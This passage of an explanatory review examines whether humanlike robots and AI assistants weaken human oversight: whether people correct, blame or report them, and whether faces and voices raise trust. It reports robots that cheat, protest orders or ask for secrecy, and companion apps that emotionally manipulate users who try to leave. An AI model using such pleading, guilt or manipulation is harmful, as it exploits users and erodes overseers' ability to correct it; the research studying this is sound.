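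One likely reason is that an adviser's form can suit some tasks better than others. Being able to smile doesn't help with remembering which photograph carried which symbol, and people may well expect a camera on a stand to be good at that. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanoid would have a larger advantage in social tasks, such as negotiating or judging a stranger's intentions, where expressions and eye contact might make it seem better qualified.

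People treat some subjects as unsuitable for machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether it understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None described following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These self-reports may flatter the participants, but they fit the idea that a machine's influence depends on whether people think it is qualified to judge the question.

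If so, a humanlike face should be riskier on questions of judgement than on questions of fact. Testing this would require giving both kinds of question to the same humanoid and the same plain device, which none of these studies did.

Ceiling effects can also hide a difference between humanoid and plain robots. All 26 people followed a plain robot out of a burning building, so a humanoid couldn't have done better, and adding one to the experiment would have shown no difference. The drone task is more informative because people kept about a third of their answers after a disagreement, which left the humanoid plenty of room to be more persuasive.

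Questionnaires explain some of the remaining differences between studies. In Salem's study, ratings fell but compliance barely changed. In the first drone experiment, a robot's physical presence raised its intelligence rating but didn't make people defer to it more. Ratings alone would have shown an effect in both studies.

In the maze study, trust correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745), but people rated their trust after deciding, and the question was about that same decision. Those who had just chosen the robot were likely to say they had trusted it, if only to be consistent. This apparent exception therefore comes from a study whose two measures were bound to agree more closely than a general trust rating and a later decision would.

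### Checking less

Most of this evidence concerns people who follow bad advice. Researchers have paid less attention to whether a lifelike form worsens the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to look for problems the machine has not flagged.

*The Development of Overtrust* shows one way to measure overtrust. Participants imagined that they were on holiday and had left a robot to feed their cat. They could call to check that the feeding had worked, but they would then miss something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. After several successful feedings, the robot failed, and the researchers counted anyone who had skipped the call as overtrusting the robot.

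That label is debatable, because people have some reason to trust a robot that has fed the cat reliably for days. But the cat could starve, so even a small chance of failure might justify a short call. Running the same scenario with a plain dispenser and with one that has a face and a name would show whether people check less often on the second.

The virtual-reality system measures this more directly because it records where people look. If people with a humanoid guide spend more time looking at its face and less at exit signs, they could miss the way out without deciding to trust the robot.

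## Do people correct, blame and report a lifelike machine that misbehaves?

A person who notices a machine's mistake still has to tell the machine or someone else. People argued with a humanoid robot when they knew it was wrong and its mistake cost them money. But in one set of experiments, about half of the participants dropped an order they had given a small robot when it protested, and in another, most people kept a sociable robot's secret from the researcher who asked about it. Each finding comes from a single laboratory, and none of the research compared a lifelike machine with a plain one.

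### Telling a machine it is wrong

The most direct evidence on whether people correct a lifelike machine comes from *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), in which 40 undergraduates played a scavenger hunt with Robovie, a humanoid robot. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), every student found at least the seven objects needed to win $20, but Robovie announced that they had found only five. One of the researchers said that most of the students argued with the robot, and that some accused it of lying or cheating.

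Most people contradicted the robot despite its humanoid body, voice and small talk. But they had just collected the objects themselves and stood to lose $20, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a cold remedy usually doesn't know the answer. The study didn't include a plainer machine that miscounted, so it can't show whether more people would have challenged a number on a screen. Fewer might have, since it is more natural to argue with something that seems to listen.

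The usual reason to expect softer corrections is the 1994 politeness experiment, in which people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating. Their ratings also varied less in that condition, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar found neither effect. The 1994 difference in favourability was about one and a half standard deviations, while Heyselaar's figures suggest that any politeness effect is unlikely to be larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

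Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average, and their age may have affected the results. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond socially to computers but that older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Experience alone doesn't explain this well, because people in their forties have presumably used computers for decades. They may have kept habits they formed when computers were new. A company that tests its complaint form on students could therefore overestimate how blunt older users will be.

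Results for other devices are mixed. Heyselaar lists social responses to a voice-operated navigation system in 2005, to the voice assistant Alexa, and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Heyselaar attributes the differences to novelty, but that does not fit the chatbot result, because chatbots were hardly familiar in 2003. Whether the device had a voice would explain most of the results equally well.

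Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Politeness might therefore increase when a face and voice are realistic enough to make people forget, or doubt, that they are dealing with a machine. However, none of these politeness studies tested whether people correct errors, and the computer in the 1994 experiment made no mistake that anyone needed to point out.

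### Trust after a mistake

People are also less likely to challenge an adviser they still trust. In the three experiments in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an animated avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, and the difference was larger under greater uncertainty. This is bad for oversight, because people who are uncertain are the least able to catch errors.

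A later experiment based on theirs found little sign of this. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, they made a guess, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and then decided. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. Trust fell differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that any of them was protected from the decline.

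This failure to replicate is inconclusive. Everyone met all four agents, so suspicion of one could have spread to the others. If the words were divided evenly, each person also saw only six per agent at each level of reliability, which is little time to gain or lose trust. It remains plausible that people forgive humanlike advisers more, but two conflicting results are weak evidence for it.

An adviser's words after a mistake may matter more than its form. When de Visser and colleagues added humanlike trust repair, such as apologising or promising to do better, the differences between the agents largely disappeared. If a plain computer can win as much forgiveness as an avatar this way, a text chatbot that apologises fluently deserves as much concern as one with a face. A system can apologise without becoming any more accurate.

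### Overruling a robot that protests

In Briggs and Scheutz's *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), students gave a Nao robot spoken orders to knock down three towers of cans, and the robot objected. The students were told that one tower was enough but that knocking down more cans was better. Beforehand, they watched a Nao put the last can on the red tower, raise its arms and say that it was very proud of its work.

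The robot then obeyed every order from some students, but with others it protested when told to knock down the red tower. It first pointed out that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it. At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. It walked slowly towards the tower with its head down only after a fourth order. In one version, the protesting robot had watched another Nao build the tower, and it objected on the builder's behalf.

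| Experiment | Robot's response | Students who left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeyed | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | Protested about its own tower | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | Protested about its own tower | 8 of 13 |
| 3 | Protested about another robot's tower | 7 of 14 |

In the second experiment, eight students spared the tower according to the paper's results section, but its discussion implies seven. With either count, about half of the 37 students who met a protesting robot spared the tower (95% interval from about a third to two thirds).

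The first experiment is weak evidence on its own. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043 from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test gives 0.087. The later groups make chance a much less likely explanation, although none of them had its own comparison with an obedient robot.

Students who did have the robot knock the tower down were often reluctant. Eight of the ten who met the protesting robot in the first experiment sent it to a different tower at some point, and the other two had left the red one until last. The ten rated their comfort with giving the order at 5.0 out of 9, compared with 8.5 among students whose robot obeyed. Some students in the protest groups tried to bargain, for example by offering to help rebuild the tower. One rebuilt a fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping to trick the robot into knocking over both.

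It is not clear why some people spared the tower and others didn't. Those who spared it were not significantly more uncomfortable than those who didn't. In the second experiment, students who forced the robot to continue were more inclined to think that someone was controlling it remotely (7.6 against 4.4 out of 9), but they said so afterwards, when that belief could have helped them justify their choice. Students in the third experiment thought their robot more autonomous than those in the second, yet they were no more likely to spare the tower.

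Every student met a Nao, so the robot's looks can't explain any of this. Briggs and Scheutz predict that people would hesitate less with a less humanoid robot, but they did not test that. Like the evidence on robots that plead not to be switched off, this evidence is about how the machine behaves.

The students also lost nothing by giving way, and Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many would have left the tower standing if they had been paid well to knock down all three. They are interested in robots that could talk people out of unethical orders, and protest might well help with that. But a robot that has misunderstood the situation could protest just as movingly, and a supervisor who gave way to it would be making a mistake. Briggs and Scheutz leave open how people would react to an unjustified protest.

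### Robots that cheat

Cheating is a good test of whether people object, because it is plainly wrong. In a 2010 experiment by Short and colleagues, a humanoid robot named Nico played rock-paper-scissors. It played fairly with some people. With others, it either announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its gesture to a winning one. According to slides by Hart, one of the researchers, in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, the game lasted 20 rounds and the robot made false announcements in three of them.

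In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), people spoke more to the robot when it cheated. They attributed more agency to it when it changed its gesture than when it only announced a false result. A false announcement could be a malfunction, but changing a gesture after the opponent has played looks like an attempt to win.

Yasuda and colleagues' own experiment tested whether any rude behaviour has this effect. Eighty people played 30 rounds against a Nao robot. Depending on the group, the robot reacted to two of its losses by changing its gesture to win, swearing, insulting the player or, in the control group, stretching its hand. Players facing the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with 15% for the insulting robot, 10% for the swearing one and 7% for the one that stretched.

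When participants wrote about the robot afterwards, only the cheating group was clearly more likely than the control group to describe it as an agent. But the cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing or insulting groups, so Yasuda and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that only cheating has this lasting effect.

People were more often amused by the swearing and the insults, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. If a company relies on users to flag bad behaviour, they may not bother to report something they found funny. They may also stay silent when an error benefits them. *Perceptions of people's dishonesty towards robots* summarises earlier work as showing that people mind a robot's cheating only when it goes against them. For example, if an assistant wrongly approves an expense claim, the claimant has no reason to complain.

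Biswas and Murray (2025), in *Robots Playing Fair?*, had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors with either a Pepper robot or Alexa. People trusted Pepper significantly more and felt more strongly that the game was fair. Whether they won or lost made no significant difference to their trust. Biswas and Murray attribute Pepper's advantage to its visible actions. Players can see a robot's move but presumably have to rely on what a loudspeaker announces, so the advantage might come from being able to check the move. In that case, a body would also make real cheating easier to catch. The study measured suspicion and trust but did not test whether anyone would have complained.

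### Who gets the blame?

After the scavenger hunt, Kahn and colleagues interviewed each student for 50 minutes. Sixty-five percent said Robovie was morally accountable to some degree for the lost prize (95% interval about 50% to 78%). They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. Every student met the same robot, so this doesn't show how much its humanlike form contributed.

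A researcher in another room was controlling Robovie, so the miscount was not the robot's own mistake. About two thirds of the students blamed the robot, at least partly, for something a person had made it do. Blame could shift from a maker to a product in the same way. People see the robot speak and act, see no sign of the people behind it, and hold it responsible because they conclude that it decided for itself.

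Bigman and colleagues similarly argue that people are more likely to hold a machine morally responsible if it seems to have certain capacities, such as acting without human input (reported in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*). In an article about Kahn's study, Time drew the worrying conclusion that if robots are to blame, essentially nobody is. A robot can't pay compensation, and blaming it puts no pressure on the company that could fix it.

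Participants in Kahn's study may also have blamed the robot's makers, since the 65% includes everyone who held the robot accountable to any degree. In a study of robots that deceive people, participants tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable, especially when the robot hid what it could do, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. People may think of the manufacturer more readily when they judge a deception described on paper than when they argue with a robot that has just cost them $20.

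In Ullman, Leite and colleagues' *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), 179 people watched videos in which either a person or a Nao robot played the board game Battleship, once honestly and once moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating lowered the person's trustworthiness rating by 3.5 points on a 7-point scale and the robot's by 3.3, so viewers judged the two about equally harshly. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers still held the robot less accountable, partly because they rated its cheating as less intentional (5.3, against 5.8 for the person). But viewers were not asked to rate accountability, and the evidence that cheating affected intentionality ratings differently for the robot and the person was only marginal (p = 0.09).

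### Keeping a robot's secret

*Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), also by Kahn and colleagues, comes closest to an experiment on reporting. Eighty-one adults toured a laboratory for 20 minutes with a guide who confided a personal failing and asked them to keep it secret. The guide was a person, a highly sociable Robovie, or a Robovie that interacted in a more rudimentary way. The experimenter later asked participants directly about the secret while the robot was present.

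| Guide | Kept the secret |
|---|---|
| Person | 67% |
| Highly sociable Robovie | 59% |
| Rudimentary Robovie | 11% |

These percentages fit three groups of 27, in which 18, 16 and 3 people kept the secret. If those counts are right, the 95% interval for the difference between the two robots is about 23 to 66 percentage points, so the sociable manner almost certainly made people more likely to stay silent. The study can't show that people are as loyal to a robot as to a person, because by the same calculation secrecy could be up to 31 points more common for the person or 17 points more common for the robot.

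Both versions of the robot were Robovie, so its appearance can't explain why people kept one version's secret much more often than the other's. In Horstmann's switch-off experiment, by contrast, a sociable manner did not make people more likely to leave the pleading robot on. The results may differ because withholding information requires no action, and because people feel that a decent person would keep a secret shared in confidence after 20 minutes of friendly conversation.

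The result is troubling for oversight because a supervisor would want to hear about a robot's failings. But it may overstate how often people would hide something serious, since participants had little reason to think their silence would hurt anyone, and telling the truth meant revealing the robot's failing in front of it. A follow-up study could question half of the participants in another room or on an anonymous form. If most of them then told the truth, a company could solve much of the problem by collecting complaints away from the machine.

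None of these experiments varied a machine's face or voice and then counted reports to a company, an employer or a regulator, so complaint figures are hard to interpret. If a company gave its text assistant a realistic face and complaints halved, the assistant might have improved, or users might have become reluctant to complain. To separate these effects, researchers could give people the same assistant as text, a voice or a realistic face, have it tell everyone the same harmful lie, and compare how many in each group report it.

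## Do realistic faces and voices make people trust AI assistants more?

There is little evidence so far that giving a language model a voice or an animated face makes people trust it more. In two small studies, people trusted a voice alone about as much as a similar assistant with a body. In a four-week trial with 981 people, emotional dependence did not differ significantly between those who typed to a chatbot and those who talked to it. However, people have rated photographs of AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than photographs of real ones when they weren't told which were which.

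### Faces that pass for real

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched 400 generated faces with photographs of 400 real people of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. When 315 people judged whether each face was real or generated, they were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy was still only 59.0% among another 219 people who first learned about the flaws image generators often leave and were told after each face whether they had been right.

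A third group of 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, the generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average, which is about 0.3 points if the real faces averaged near the middle of the scale. Smiles do not explain the difference, because 65.5% of the real faces were smiling and only 58.8% of the generated ones were. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust.

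This result comes from comparing photographs of strangers, so it doesn't show whether people trust an assistant more when it has a face. We also can't infer much from a 0.3-point difference in first impressions about whether someone would check what a face told them about their medicine. The result is therefore weak evidence that realistic avatars are dangerous, though it is often used to argue that they are.

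#### Newer faces

The 48% figure is also out of date, though it is unclear in which direction. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits they made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, but two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-generated. If the researchers drew each person's 20 pictures evenly from the pool, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Still, participants clearly did much better than those in 2022. Those who noticed skin texture or a painting-like look tended to score higher.

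Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that people could not reliably tell AI-generated images from real photographs even when they knew the face (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*). How easily people can spot a fake seems to depend heavily on the generator and on which pictures the researchers choose, so any single detection rate will soon be out of date.

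Among people using phones in Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among people using computers, the drop between those ages was about 9 points. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) reports that detecting AI-generated faces and detecting AI-generated voices are not a single skill, so being good at one may not help with the other.

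People's confidence has not reliably indicated how well they can tell AI faces from human ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real human faces, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. But in Kim and Kim's experiment, more confident people were more accurate. Perhaps the newer pictures had flaws that people could learn to recognise.

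#### When people know that the face is artificial

Detection matters more for fraud, where somebody is pretending to be a person, than for an assistant, which the user normally knows is an AI. For assistants, the important question is how people respond to a realistic face that they know is artificial.

In the 2026 EEG study, telling people a face was AI-made changed how they evaluated it, so ratings of unlabelled faces are a poor guide to how people will treat a labelled avatar. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers showed people real photographs labelled as either authentic or AI-generated. The label made no difference to how people responded to angry faces, so being told that a face is artificial does not seem to cancel every reaction to it.

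### The uncanny valley with money at stake

Mori predicted that people would feel uneasy about a face that is nearly but not quite human. The EEG study treats Nightingale and Farid's trust result as the opposite of that prediction. This seems too strong, because Mori also predicted that the unease would fade as a face came very close to human, and people could not tell the faces in Nightingale and Farid's study from real ones. The result does show that people cannot rely on unease to detect a good fake.

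People risk nothing by giving a rating, so some researchers have tested the uncanny valley with decisions about money. In one experiment, people who saw the faces of 80 real robots liked the imperfectly humanlike ones less, as Mori predicted, and their trust in the robots showed a similar dip in an investment game. Small differences in facial expression, of the kind people use to judge one another, also influenced their decisions.

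Real robots differ in many ways besides their human-likeness. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* describes a more controlled set of faces. The researchers found five pictures of robots that people had called uncanny, then altered each in steps to look more like a machine or more like a human. People rated each image from −100 to +100 for human-likeness, pleasantness and trustworthiness. This first study aimed to find the series that best reproduced the uncanny valley. Results from that series can therefore show how people treat an uncanny face, but not how common the valley is.

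The finding in the paper's title fits the two dimensions of mind that Gray and colleagues identified. The extent to which people saw a machine as able to feel affected their generosity towards it, while the extent to which they saw it as able to think and act affected their trust in it. An avatar with a sensitive face might therefore gain sympathy without making its answers more persuasive.

#### Believing a promise

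In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, a 2021 experiment, players chose between taking €5 and leaving the outcome to a partner. The partner was a human, a humanoid robot called FACE, or a computer in a box. A cooperative partner took €10 and gave the player a five-in-six chance of winning €12, worth €10 on average. A selfish partner took €14 and left the player with nothing. Trusting the partner therefore paid more on average than taking the €5 only if the partner was more likely than not to cooperate.

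When the humanoid promised to cooperate, people trusted it more, but only if they saw it as very similar to a human. The pattern was similar with the human partner but not with the box. This is some of the better evidence that a humanlike form can affect a costly decision. However, the researchers could not control who saw the robot as humanlike, and naturally trusting people may be quicker to see a robot that way.

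*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports a 2026 trust game in which 400 US residents played for real money. The researchers varied whether the partner was a human or an AI, and how warm and competent it seemed. As the title indicates, people trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed cold.

These games measure whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly rather than keep the money. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction needs to know whether the answer is right, and a warm face is poor evidence of that. A face may well affect people's trust in an assistant's fairness more than their trust in its accuracy.

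### The same kind of model, with and without a body

In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), Wen, Wu and colleagues asked ten psychology practitioners to play a distressed first-year student and talk to an AI "peer". Each had four conversations of five to seven minutes, two with a voice alone and two with a virtual human on a screen. In each pair, one version was a general chatbot and the other followed a structure taken from cognitive behavioural therapy. The table gives the practitioners' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

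| | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

The voice did better on every measure, but ten people are too few to show that this was more than chance. Even if we treat all the ratings as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in trust runs from about 1.5 points in favour of the voice to 0.6 points in favour of the virtual human. The study can't show that a face lowers trust, but it makes a large increase unlikely, at least for this virtual human and similar participants.

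The interviews suggest that participants disagreed more than the averages show. One practitioner liked having "a friendly face that makes it easier to talk", while another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. A third said that a voice alone left them free to imagine someone they trusted. Younger participants tended to like the virtual human, while older ones tended to feel pressured by it. All the participants were acting, so none had a real problem to solve or anything to lose from bad advice.

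#### A crossword with a robot

Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), in *Botson*, compared a voice assistant with a physical robot. Six people worked on a small crossword with help from the voice version of ChatGPT and from Botson, a little 3D-printed robot that waves, dances or makes other gestures to suit the mood of its replies. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made Botson look obviously robotic because earlier studies had found that people trusted very humanlike robots less.

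The six participants rated the voice assistant 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the robot 2.83. When the researchers asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, the average was 3.00, which is neutral. That could mean that all six were indifferent or that three trusted each assistant more.

The robot's low helpfulness score may have had causes other than its body. Botson spoke in a deliberately robotic synthetic voice and kept its replies to about 30 words, and people had to press a button to start a conversation. Participants said talking to ChatGPT flowed better, especially because its voice sounded more natural. They could also check answers against the crossword's squares, so they had less need to judge the assistants by their manner. A lifelike form might matter more when users can't check the answers.

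#### A virtual nurse's uniform

*A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) had a larger sample but no comparison condition. In the study, 165 adults over 40 in the Netherlands, the UK and the US watched two videos of a hospital avatar that answered questions using the hospital's brochures. For the first video, they imagined they were about to have a hip replacement, and for the second, that a relative had become delirious after surgery. On a scale from 0 to 6, trust averaged 3.92 for the first and 4.31 for the second, both above the midpoint of 3.

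We can't tell from these figures whether the avatar's face increased trust, because nobody read the same answers as text or heard them without a face. The avatar also wore the hospital's uniform and stood in front of its logo. Boumans and colleagues had predicted that the uniform and logo would increase trust, but they couldn't test this because every viewer saw them. People may have been rating the hospital, much as participants in the obedience studies may have been obeying the university.

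#### A body made of sound

In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant a body that people could hear but not see. Twenty-four people had three-minute chats with it. In some chats, its voice seemed to come from a particular place in the room, and in some, people also heard it doing things such as typing on a laptop.

Both additions made people feel more strongly that the assistant was there with them. But the sounds of activity also made it seem less attentive, gave people a worse impression of it and reduced their understanding of what it said. Greater social presence therefore does not always bring greater trust. The loss of understanding may matter more for oversight, since people who miss part of an answer are less able to question it.

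None of these four studies recorded whether people acted on a wrong answer. Holbrook's drone task did, but it used scripted advisers, not a language model. A talking humanoid in that task swayed people barely more than a text box did.

### Four weeks of text or voice

People in all of these experiments spent minutes with the assistant, and a voice might have more influence after weeks of use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, tested this with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended.

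The trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four.

This null result is stronger evidence than those from the smaller studies. If a third of the participants used each mode, the trial had about a 72% chance of detecting a difference between any two modes of 0.2 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small. Voice could still have a smaller effect, or a large effect on a few vulnerable people that doesn't show up in the averages.

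People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever mode they used. People who trusted it more and felt more drawn to it were more emotionally dependent on it. These are correlations, so heavy use may cause dependence, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also did not test whether people noticed the chatbot's mistakes, and someone can depend on an assistant for comfort while still doubting its facts.

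#### What OpenAI expected and found

OpenAI helped run the trial and reported on it alongside its own usage data in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues hypothesized that real-time speech would encourage more emotional use than text. They also warned that an emotionally engaging chatbot may manipulate people's social and emotional needs in ways that harm them in the long run.

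The usage data seemed to support the hypothesis. The researchers ran automated classifiers on 398,707 conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most of these cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

But ChatGPT's users choose their own mode, and someone who wants to talk about a bad day may be more likely to choose voice than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. When the trial assigned modes at random, the mode made no significant difference to how people fared. The more advanced voice mode, in which a single model handles speech directly, also produced slightly fewer emotional cues than the older one, which read out written replies. Phang and colleagues suggest that people had not yet got used to the advanced mode.

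The OpenAI paper gives a more positive account of the trial than Fang and colleagues do. It reports that people who used voice had better emotional well-being once the analysis controlled for how long they used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because using voice rather than text can itself affect how long people talk. Suppose moderately lonely people have long conversations when they use voice, but only very lonely people type for as long. Among people with the same long hours, voice users would then have started out less lonely on average than text users, and voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect. The simple comparison between the assigned groups avoids this problem, and it showed no significant effect.

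Voice assistants have also changed since the trial. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time and handle interruptions. A voice that converses more like a person might have effects that older voices did not.

### Delay, lip movement and wording

Studies that compare a voice with an avatar rarely change only the face. In Wen's study, the voice came from ChatGPT and the virtual human came from a different company's product, made by Soul Machines, so the two may also have differed in voice and reply speed.

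Delay is a particular problem for avatars. People in conversation usually leave gaps of about a fifth of a second between turns, whereas a language model that has to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it out can take several seconds. This hardly matters in a text chat, but an avatar that stares silently for two seconds looks confused or broken.

*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) tested ways of covering the delay before an avatar replies. Eighteen people in virtual reality talked to an avatar that took about two seconds to respond. While they waited, it did nothing, said something like "Hmm", showed a loading symbol above its head, or tapped its fingers or looked around as if thinking. The thinking gestures made it seem more lifelike and socially present than the loading symbol did, and the symbol made it seem less human.

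The experiment did not measure trust, but it shows that a small change in what an avatar does during a delay can alter people's impression of it. An experiment with a slow avatar could therefore appear to show that faces lower trust when the delay is the cause. There is also a trade-off, because the loading symbol accurately showed what was happening and reminded people that they were using a computer, which might help someone who needs to stay critical.

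Poor lip movement could have a similar effect. Hamada and Gu's tool, Deskmate, adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant. It moves the avatar's mouth according to features of the sound such as loudness, without recognising individual speech sounds, so the mouth will not always match the words. People might find such an avatar less credible than a voice alone, while better animation could make it more credible. Deskmate can also show the same avatar with a still face, so researchers could separate the effect of having a face from the effect of how it moves.

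De Visser's experiments with apologies suggested that wording can raise trust without a face. In Wen's study, the therapy-based version scored 7.45 for trust and the general version 7.1, a difference of 0.35 points. The difference between the voice and the virtual human was slightly larger, at 0.45 points. Both differences could be due to chance, but there is no reason to assume that the face matters more than the wording.

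The form of an assistant can also change the conversation. Fang and colleagues found that people and the chatbot behaved differently across the trial's conditions, even though the outcomes did not differ significantly. If an avatar makes people say more about themselves, the model may give more personal replies, which people may then trust more. A company that wants to predict the effect of adding a face should include these changes, but a researcher testing whether the face itself is persuasive has to keep the words the same.

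Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether their avatars have any effect, but they suggest a test in which everyone hears the same recorded speech. With recordings, researchers could also put identical mistakes into each version and count how many people followed them. But people could not ask follow-up questions, which is one of the main ways they catch a language model's errors.

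## Do people resist leaving or losing an assistant they are attached to?

People often keep talking to a chatbot after saying goodbye if its reply gives them a reason to, and thousands have protested when a company withdrew a model they liked. The best experiments used typed conversations, so a chatbot doesn't need a lifelike face or voice to keep people talking.

The closest software equivalents to switching off a robot are ending a conversation, deleting a companion and, for the company that runs the model, withdrawing it.

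### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched about 25,700 conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" (got to go). Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer ones.

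The rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, which the researchers take as a sign that engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But the search covered every message, so longer conversations also had more chances to include one of the 60 phrases.

The researchers then tested how six popular apps reply to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, followed by a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Five of the apps sent emotionally manipulative replies in 37.4% of their 1,000 conversations, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, sent none.

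About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied the chatbot would suffer, and 13% described holding the user back or refusing permission to go. The apps sent these messages after only four exchanges, so a user does not have to be devoted to receive them. The "user" in the audit was a program, so the audit did not measure how people respond.

### Which replies kept people talking?

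To find that out, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people type messages to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

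| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

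All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's best-known figure is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent after Jessie hinted at "one more thing". The ratio is so large because at most 23% of people answered the neutral farewell. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds (95% interval roughly 66 to 98 seconds).

The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to answer, whereas anyone told there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. A comparison with a harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, would show how much of the effect depends on manipulation. Participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they may not have wanted to leave.

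#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after all five replies, but not for the extra time. This suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. But people rated these feelings after the conversation ended, so some who stayed longer may have inferred from staying that they were curious.

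The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Even when Jessie "grabbed" their arm, 44% of those who replied were polite, and one offered to talk again after 8 p.m. This looks like the politeness towards computers that the media equation predicts. But someone who writes back "You can't stop me" is resisting the machine, although the message counts as engagement in the experiment.

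The hint seems to work even without attachment. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it was about as effective after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. Those conversations were too short to show what would happen after months with the same companion.

#### What it costs the company

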